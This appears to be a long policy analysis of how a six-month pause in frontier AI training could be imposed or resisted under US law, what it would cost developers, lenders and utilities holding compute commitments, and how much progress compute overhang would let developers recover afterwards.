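Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That objection concerns the list of traits, which also has a second problem. A developer knows how many FLOP it plans to use before a training run begins, but often discovers what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. A ban on traits may therefore take effect only after someone has built the forbidden system. The bill's general pause on advanced development would avoid this, but it would also stop much harmless work. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive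 self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

Less drastic bills have also failed so far. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted, so the bill's level of support is unknown. Opposition to these bills does not follow party lines neatly. Earlier that month another senator had blocked a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, in the same way, The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026).

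A mandatory review does not always come with the power to stop a model. Another Warner bill, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the government access to frontier models before release. But officials could not refuse approval or make the developer fix any problems they found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

A stronger draft bill by Senate negotiators from both parties would let the federal government block unsafe models, make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll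 Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By early December, Cruz himself was close to proposing a bill with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*.

| Measure | What it could halt | Status in early December 2026 |
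|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale of a model in the EU | In force; enforceable since 2 August |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | In force; voluntary |
| US export-control directive | Foreigners' access to a model, and in practice everyone's | Power in force; the June directive ended on 30 June |
| Secure AI Act | Nothing; it requires access for testing | Not law |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release of unsafe models | Not law |
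| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development, superintelligence and its "precursors" | Not law |

### Making a company work for the state

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, is the main American law for directing private industry. A president can require a company to accept defence orders that it is capable of filling, and to fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also decide who gets to use materials, services and facilities. The act defines "national defense" to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president could plausibly argue that it includes frontier AI. Someone who wilfully refuses an order risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but a large company would worry more about an injunction. Most of the act, including these powers, expires unless Congress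 renews it, which Congress has done more than 50 times.

To compel a company to train a model under the act, the government would argue that training is a service, that the company is plainly capable of it and that national defence requires it. President Biden had already used the act's information-gathering powers in October 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

But asking for a report is much easier to justify than ordering someone to build a model. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or makes only for its own use. Developers mostly sell the use of finished models; they train new base models for themselves and then decide whether to sell access. A company that also trains models to order for customers would have weaker grounds for refusing. The government could rewrite the regulations, but it would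 then have to persuade a court that Congress meant to let presidents order products that don't exist yet.

Forcing a company to train a frontier model would also be difficult in practice. An army can specify a shell precisely and reject defective ones, but a frontier training run depends on a long series of judgements by a few hundred people, and a company that thinks the model is dangerous has little reason to make them quickly or well. Its researchers can also resign, since the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. A court would probably be much more willing to let the government buy priority access to an existing model than to order a company to train a new one.

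Presidents have used the Defense Production Act to start production or supply, or to keep it going. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, Clinton and then Bush used it to keep gas companies selling to a utility that was running out of money. In March 2020, Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never made but was already preparing to produce. A month later, after Covid-19 outbreaks had closed several meatpacking plants, he gave the agriculture secretary power under the act to keep such plants running. This is the closest American precedent for the government overriding a shutdown that employers had made for safety. The plants reopened, apparently without a binding order to any of them, so no court had to decide how far the power went.

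One part of the act could help a pause by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. A president who considered uncontrolled AI a threat to national defence could use this provision to sponsor a joint limit on training without waiting for a new antitrust exemption, though the present administration is unlikely to do so.

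### Steel mills, coal mines and gold mines

A president who could not order a company to train models might try to take it over. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holding that Congress had not authorised the seizure and that the president's role as commander in chief did not give him power over private factories at home.

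Courts have since usually applied the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. The legality of an order to keep training would therefore depend on how a court read the Defense Production Act. Recent rulings suggest that courts would read it strictly. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. Congress has explicitly given the energy secretary the power to keep power stations running, which Wright used for the Campbell coal plant, but it has passed nothing similar for AI.

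The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A provision in the Selective Service Act still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. It applies mainly to goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and a model with hundreds of millions of civilian users is hard to fit into that category.

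The government would usually have to pay for a company it took over, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court made the government cover losses it had caused while in charge. A government that seized a developer would presumably owe rent for its data centres and some compensation for its lost business, which could cost an enormous amount at 2026 prices.

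Orders to stop are usually cheaper for the government than orders to keep going. In 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines so that miners would move to mining more useful metals. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that they were owed nothing because the government had not taken over the mines or used them. In 2002 the Court also held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. Congress could therefore probably impose a pause of six months or a year on AI training without paying the developers, although a long ban that made their property worthless would be harder to defend.

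### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence of how the US government treats a developer that sets limits comes from a dispute over how models could be used. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept training and selling models throughout, so the dispute did not involve a pause.

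In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on American systems. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic's models are essential to national security and the other that they endanger it. The Pentagon chose the label, which it announced the next day and formally applied in March under two procurement laws.

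Two courts have reached opposite conclusions on the two designations, and both rulings can be in force at once because the designations rest on different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

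Officials could apply the appeals court's reasoning to any company whose restrictions they disliked, because every developer can influence its own models, at least through updates. The reasoning would fit a pause less well, since a company that stops training changes nothing in the models the government already uses. The label is also a poor way to obtain more AI, because it punishes a company that has stopped developing models by excluding the ones it still sells.

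The threat to use the Defense Production Act remains the closest known case of a government trying to compel work from a frontier developer, and it concerned safeguards, not training. China's government has other ways to press its companies. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips. This pressure concerned how DeepSeek trained its models, and it delayed the next one because the chips had technical problems.

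### Trump's answer to the slowdown calls

When the heads of several developers asked for a slower pace in September, the administration rejected the idea for conflicting reasons. Garekar reports that Trump called the danger "a hoax" and asked when industry leaders had ever wanted rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, by contrast, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would help Anthropic by protecting it from newer rivals.

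Sacks also made a better argument, that a developer already has a selfish reason to slow down because it could face huge lawsuits if its product enables a serious cyberattack. This is true, but the incentive depends on victims being able to trace the damage to a model and on the developer having enough money to pay for it. Neither is certain in the kind of disaster Amodei describes.

On 29 September Trump invited the companies to the White House and signed an accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. Each company that trains frontier models promised four layers of control, Mascellino explains. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and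 an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

None of this requires a company to stop training when a control fails, and the accord has no penalty for breaking it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and some were already doing part of what they promised. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

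The accord could still matter for a later pause. A board committee that receives an audit that finds problems has a written warning, and directors who ignore it may have trouble defending themselves in court after an accident. Any effect depends on how independent the auditors are.

Trump formally announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that the country "continues to lead the World", in his words, and to protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). This role is broader than that of the law-enforcement body he had seemed to promise in September. A coordinating group has no legal power over companies beyond what its member agencies already have. It can set deadlines under the accord, as it did for the auditors, but it cannot fine a company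 for missing one or order one to train models.

### If a federal contractor stopped for six months

Suppose a developer with a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million announces on 1 January that it will train no models until July. It keeps selling its existing models, including to the federal government. What could the government lawfully do in response?

If a developer paused, a government department that buys its models would start with the contract. If the developer promised only access to current models, it is not in breach. If it promised a new model by April, the department could end the contract for default and, under standard federal terms, charge the company the extra cost of buying elsewhere. Even without a breach, the government can end most contracts it no longer wants, though it then pays for work already done. A large developer could easily absorb the loss, since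 the contract is tiny compared with what it spends on compute.

The government could next place a priority order under the Defense Production Act, if the act were in force. The developer would probably have to serve defence users first. It might also have to adapt an existing model for them, if it already did such work for other customers. An order to start a new frontier training run would end up in court. The judges might decide quickly, but the appeals court took nearly seven months to rule on Anthropic's designation, and after a similar delay the pause would be over.

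The developer's idle chips would be an easier target. Under the power to allocate facilities, the president might be able to order the company to rent them to another developer or a national laboratory. No researcher would have to act against their conscience, and a judge could follow the argument without deciding what training is. The government would have to ensure that the owner was paid and explain why it could not rent chips on the market. If the developer had already switched the chips to serving paying customers, those customers would lose their service. This seems to be the strongest compulsory option, and it would let a rival use the company's computers to catch up.

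Officials might also declare the developer a supply-chain risk. The appeals court's ruling would support them, but the California ruling would weigh against them if they seemed to be punishing the company for its public warnings about AI. They could deny it future contracts, grants and sites on federal land, subject to the same limit on retaliation. The Commerce Department could refuse licences for its overseas data centres if it had a security reason.

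Taking over the company would require a new law and a great deal of money. Congress could pass the law and set up a national project built around the developer, but it could not make the researchers stay.

The president could avoid most of these fights by giving the developer's rivals more contracts and faster permits. This would require no new legal power, and each month of such help would shrink the developer's lead.

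## What a pause does to money already committed

A developer that stops training still owes money for chips, buildings and electricity, often for years. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs expects capital spending across the whole industry to total about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, according to R&D World.

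A six-month pause would directly waste only a small part of the $3 trillion already committed. On a 30-year lease, six months' rent is a sixtieth of the total. Most of the money is at risk only if investors come to doubt that the computers will ever earn back their cost.

### Who would lose money

Developers rent much of their compute under contracts that require payment whether or not they use the chips, so a developer bears the loss from idle chips for as long as it can pay. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $800 billion, calculated from the prospectus the company filed before selling shares. They include about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips, arranged through the chip designer Broadcom, and about $115 billion with Google's cloud business. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft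 and up to $86 billion for two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, according to *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total. The draft prospectus included up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation, so the totals depend partly on what counts as a commitment.

Anthropic could get through a six-month halt in training. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that its compute bill is running at close to $40 billion a year. Its cash would cover more than three years of compute at that rate, or about 15 months if the bill kept growing fourfold a year. It would also still be selling its existing models.

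If a developer could not pay, the loss would pass to whoever owns or guarantees the chips. Broadcom is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, so it carries some of its customer's risk, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia made a similar promise in September 2025, when it agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips, cannot sell before April 2032. In a long pause, a chip maker with such promises outstanding would lose new orders and also have to pay for old ones.

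The Bank of England had this kind of arrangement in mind when it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank thinks that the opacity makes trouble in one area more likely to spread and that share prices depend on AI delivering the expected profits. A pause could make profits fall short of those expectations, though the Bank was not writing about one.

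Most of these bonds are probably safe from a short pause, because companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet can repay them with income from their other businesses. Lenders to a single site take more risk. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to own a $27 billion campus in Louisiana. Meta leases the site for only four years at first, with options to extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years, it owes the owners a capped payment for any fall in the site's value. A pause at a renewal date could therefore cost the owners far more than one between renewals.

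Utilities commit money for even longer. Entergy, the local utility, is building three gas plants for the same campus under a 15-year contract with Meta. Such plants usually run for 30 years or more, and households would have to pay the remaining cost if Meta left. Ohio's regulator has partly addressed this problem. Since July 2025, new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they signed up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Under those terms, a developer that paused would keep paying for most of the power it had stopped using.

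Taxpayers' direct exposure is small by comparison. The government's two Energy Department credits and its Intel stake total about $11.5 billion, less than half a per cent of the five companies' commitments. That exposure could grow in a crisis. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI chips, but withdrew the remark within hours. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, though no company had yet asked for one.

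### How much compute would stand idle

The most important figure here is how companies divide their chips between training, experiments and customers, but few publish it. Anthropic's prospectus gives the best recent evidence. Most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2024, with about $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for running models.

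But research and development covers much more than frontier training. Epoch AI thought that most of OpenAI's $5 billion went on experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority on the final training runs of released models. Training GPT-6 Astra also seems to have needed only a small share of OpenAI's computing power. The 140,000 H100s that could have trained it in 100 days are about 5 per cent of the two to three million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was probably using at the end of 2025, and its stock has grown since.

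A pause on the largest training runs would free up about a twentieth of a developer's chips, and one that covered all research on making models more capable might free up two thirds. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses 66 per cent as the share for such research in an illustrative company that is not slowing down. In its example of a company that is slowing down, that share falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Few chips need to stand idle in such a slowdown, because the company moves them to other work.

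Safety research could absorb only some of the freed chips at first. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that safety research used about 6 per cent of the company's research compute in one week of July, and that research led by AI systems used about 12 per cent, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic expects these proportions to shift if developers agree to slow down together. If research takes two thirds of all Anthropic's compute, safety takes about 4 per cent of the total, and tripling it would use only another 8 per cent, so most of the freed chips would have to serve customers or sit idle.

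### A one-gigawatt site

In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia for chips and related equipment. Take $55 billion as the total. Accountants at the big cloud companies spread the cost of servers over five to six years, so suppose the $35 billion of equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20. Suppose also that the owner's money costs 8 per cent a year. Over six months the site then costs its owner:

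- $3.5 billion as the chips lose value
- $0.5 billion as the building and power equipment do
- $2.2 billion for the use of the money

That is $6.2 billion, whether or not anyone uses the chips. An idle chip hardly wears out, but it still loses value because better chips come out.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle suggests what the site could earn. According to press reports in September 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay about $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or $13.3 billion a year for each gigawatt. At that rate, six months' rent for the whole site would be $6.7 billion, of which the owner would spend about $0.3 billion on electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour.

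If training stops on a share *s* of the site, and the owner finds other customers for those chips for a fraction *f* of the six months at a fraction *p* of the normal rent, the loss in billions of dollars is

$$s\,\bigl[\,6.2 - f\,(6.7p - 0.3)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose it takes a month to move the chips to inference and the new customers pay 20 per cent less than the contract price, so that *f* is 5/6 and *p* is 0.8.

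| What stops | Share of the site | Loss if the chips stand idle | Loss if rented out for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final training run | 5% | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| All research on more capable models | 66% | $4.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Everything, at a site used only for training | 100% | $6.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

Renting the chips out recovers about two thirds of the loss. The result depends a good deal on how long chips stay useful. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that they last only two to three years. With a three-year life, the loss in the middle row becomes $5.6 billion if the chips sit idle and $2.8 billion if they are rented out.

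The loss also depends on how many developers stop at once. A single company could easily rent out its chips while compute is scarce. But the five developers with the most compute use somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute, and if they all released two thirds of their chips, the supply for everyone else would grow by up to a half. At the recent rate of growth, the world takes about five months to add that much compute. The market could probably absorb the extra supply, but at a lower rent. At half the normal rent, the loss in the middle row rises to $2.4 billion.

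### Why expectations could cost more than idle chips

A pause also changes what people expect the chips to earn afterwards. At the Oracle price, five years of rent for a gigawatt are worth about $53 billion today, discounted at 8 per cent. If a pause convinced customers that future models would be less useful, and rents stayed 20 per cent lower for all five years, the site would lose $10.6 billion in value. That is more than twice the cost of leaving two thirds of its chips idle for six months. A lasting 8 per cent fall in rents would cost as much as leaving those chips idle.

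The effect is much larger for a developer's shares. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, according to figures that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes from Bloomberg. At that rate, it would need more than 230 years to earn its own market value, so investors are paying almost entirely for models that do not exist yet. If every future profit arrived six months late, and investors discount by 10 per cent a year, the company would be worth about 4.7 per cent less:

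$$\$1.75\text{ trillion} \times \left(1 - 1.1^{-0.5}\right) \approx \$81\text{ billion}$$

Leaving two thirds of Anthropic's chips idle for the same six months would waste about $13 billion. The $81 billion figure is probably too high for a joint pause, because Anthropic would sell its current models for longer before anyone made them obsolete. It is probably too low if the pause let a rival overtake Anthropic.

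### What share prices did

Anthropic had no listed shares in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. He also published his essay on a Saturday, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), and other company leaders had agreed with him before American markets reopened. This makes it hard to separate the market's reaction to his essay from its reaction to their replies.

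Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, its shares' seventh day of trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and 15.9 per cent over the day. If they began the day near the offer price of $83, the company's market value rose by roughly $240 billion. That is far more than a six-week delay could plausibly save or cost, since Anthropic's whole compute bill for six weeks is under $5 billion.

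Something else must explain most of the rise. Nolan writes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. A German market report, *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026), describes enthusiasm returning to the stock market at the same time. Fortune reported that the shares had also fallen below their offer price within a week of listing, so they may have been recovering. An analyst would usually compare a share's movement on the day with its normal response to the wider market, but estimating that response requires months of price data, and Anthropic had six days.

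Shares in chip makers have a longer history, and they can respond strongly to expectations. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its value, nearly $600 billion, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to have matched leading American models with far fewer chips. Investors feared that developers would need less hardware, although nobody had cancelled an order or switched off a data centre. By late June the shares were at a new record. The one-day fall was a very poor guide to DeepSeek's effect on chip demand, and any price move after a pause should be read with the same caution.

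### Whether the money makes a pause harder

Economists advise ignoring sunk costs, which are already spent and can't be recovered. But much of the $800 billion Anthropic has committed is not sunk, because the company hasn't paid it yet. Dina reports that compute took 58 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 per cent in the second. If compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will double in six months to about $20 billion a quarter, more than the company's current quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. Revenue has to grow quickly to keep up, and managers who believe that only better models will bring in that revenue have a strong reason to keep training them.

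Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He finds that its business plan centers on having AI systems improve AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Prospectuses exist partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to stress the danger of falling behind. Still, it is awkward for a company to sell shares on those terms and later pause for a year.

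*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes the accusation more directly. Anthropic weakened its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation, and dropped its promise to pause in the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is suggestive but proves little, because Anthropic's valuation has risen for most of its life, so almost anything it did would have coincided with a higher one. The November delay also counts against the accusation, since it came when Anthropic's financial commitments were larger than ever, although six weeks is a modest test.

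Outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to end a pause. Its founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's legal form also requires directors to balance profit against the responsible development of AI, which should help them defend a pause in court. Lenders and suppliers have more influence because Anthropic needs them to agree to the next contract. They seem willing for now, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) considers financing unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute.

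The same figures support a different conclusion, that developers and their lenders should want to plan a pause before they need one. With notice, a developer can find inference customers, postpone deliveries and choose a date between lease renewals. After a serious accident, it may have no inference customers, because a government frightened enough may block finished models too, as the US government did in June. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, six months without sales would cost it $34 billion in revenue. Insurance might not help much, since *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover the harm.

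The one-gigawatt site gives a rough idea of when planning pays. A planned pause on research costs its owner $1.3 billion. Suppose an accident would empty the whole site for six months, at a cost of $6.2 billion, and lower rents by 20 per cent for five years, for another $10.6 billion. The planned pause is then worth its price if it reduces the chance of such an accident by at least

$$\frac{1.3}{6.2 + 10.6} \approx 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

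If the planned pause lowered rents by 5 per cent for five years, the threshold would rise to about 24 points. An owner who puts the chance of an accident at 2 per cent would not pay for a pause on these grounds, because the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Amodei also fears an accident within six to twelve months, which leaves little time to renegotiate five-year leases.

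## How much progress a pause delays

The owner of that one-gigawatt site would bear the cost of a six-month pause, but the pause might delay more capable models by much less than six months. New chips would keep arriving during the pause, even though developers could not use them for large training runs. Researchers would keep improving their methods on smaller models, and any developer not covered by the pause would keep training.

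AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from a group that studies the future of AI, describes two extremes for how much a pause delays a developer. In one, the developer resumes progress at its old rate, so a six-month pause delays it by six months. In the other, it quickly catches up to where it would have been, so the pause causes almost no delay. Its author expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but does not know where. The second extreme depends mainly on compute overhang, meaning chips that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability afterward.

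### What builds up in six months

At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found in the capacity to run AI agents, the capacity available after a six-month pause would be

$$4.6^{6/12} \approx 2.1$$

times the capacity at the start. A developer that kept its share of the world's chips could give a resumed run 2.1 times as much as before. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow, and at threefold a year the figure would be 1.7.

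A factor of 2.1 is a normal increase. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.2-fold every six months. The resumed run would therefore be about as large as the one the developer would have started on that date without a pause. With the pause, though, nobody would have trained and studied the model in between.

The 4.6-fold figure also measures how agents generate text, which differs from most training work. An agent generates text one piece at a time, and its speed often depends more on the chip's memory than on its arithmetic. Pre-training is mostly arithmetic, so the 2.6-fold yearly growth in raw computing power gives a resumed run only about 1.6 times the compute. Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because the model spends much of it attempting tasks as an agent would. The 2.1-fold figure applies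 most directly to agents that help with research, and a pause on training would not stop them.

Both figures assume that the number of chips limits the size of a run. GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed only about a twentieth of OpenAI's chips, so a developer could already train something much larger if it diverted chips from experiments and customers. To that extent, an overhang exists without a pause. But a developer that wanted ten times as many chips would wait a long time for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the computers.

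Methods also improve during a pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements and estimates how many of them researchers could have found under a cap on compute. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow discovery dramatically, though caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute that frontier models used in 2025 might begin to slow it. This conclusion may overestimate how much researchers can learn from small experiments, because the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale.

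*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a bigger role. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. The paper assumes that researchers find better methods by running experiments, so less compute also slows discovery. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In its illustrative forecast, slower compute growth delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

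The two papers are compatible, because the first is about a limit on the size of each run and the second is about a limit on the total compute for training and experiments. A pause on large runs does not reduce total compute, and it frees some chips for experiments. The forecast also assumes that AI cannot speed up research without extra chips, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than it is now.

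Developers can also improve a model they already have. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as K3 with more post-training. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), K3.1 Pro was set to narrow the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on one index from 12 points to 3. A pause that covered only pre-training would have allowed all of that gain.

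### How much delay is left

Suppose that without a pause the chips available for a run grow 2.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold, and that capability depends on the product of the two. During a six-month pause, a share *c* of the normal growth in chips continues, and a share *a* of the normal progress in methods. Both shares are on a logarithmic scale, so *a* = ½ means that methods improve as much in six months as they usually do in three. On the day training resumes, the developer is behind its old trend by this many months:

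$$6 \times \frac{(1-c)\ln 2.6 + (1-a)\ln 3}{\ln 2.6 + \ln 3}$$

| Supply of new chips during the pause | Growth in chips | Delay if research runs at half pace | Delay if research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter more than normal | 1.77-fold | 1.1 months | 2.7 months |
| Normal | 1.61-fold | 1.6 months | 3.2 months |
| Half of normal | 1.31-fold | 2.8 months | 4.4 months |
| None | No growth | 4.4 months | 6 months |

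If chips and research both continued as normal, the formula would give no delay, although the developer would still miss what it would have learned from training a model during the pause. A six-month delay requires both to stop.

As the first row shows, an Apollo-sized programme of public construction would shorten the delay by at most about half a month. This assumes that the programme raises the supply of chips by a quarter, as much as it would raise spending.

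Berg and Ho expected pooling American chips to produce a four- or fivefold gain, more than the roughly 2.8-fold gain from six months of normal progress in chips and methods. A government that used a six-month pause to assemble a national project could therefore undo the whole delay on the day the pause ended.

A limit on compute works in the opposite direction, as the last row shows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that countries prepare to monitor and restrict both chips and training, so that they could halt frontier AI together. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours such a halt, and think it might have to last decades. For a six-month pause, a limit on chips is a crude measure, because it would also hurt customers who only want to use existing models. And if factories kept running, chips would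 pile up in warehouses and the overhang would move there.

A government could avoid much of the jump by lifting its limit slowly. AI Impacts suggests auditing training runs, or perhaps raising the limit gradually, instead of ending it on a fixed date. A limit that started at the size of the largest run before the pause and rose by 14 per cent a month would allow the usual fivefold yearly growth but keep the largest runs six months behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report recommending that the United States and China pursue a "verified slowdown", a related approach in which companies in several countries scale up slowly. Raising a limit gradually requires years of enforcement, though, while a simple pause requires months.

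### Evidence on whether developers would catch up

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress found no good example of a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947. Large gains came only from 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching its old trend.

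A commenter on the version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* posted to the forum LessWrong offers a possible counterexample. Treaties limited warships between the world wars, and tonnage seems to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for those of the other great powers. Countries were also preparing for another war, so the surge in shipbuilding may have had little to do with the treaties.

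The essay gives several reasons why catch-up growth might be rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions, and investors and talented staff leave a field that might stay closed. Chip purchases may also fall when large training runs are forbidden, because AI developers are among the biggest customers for advanced chips.

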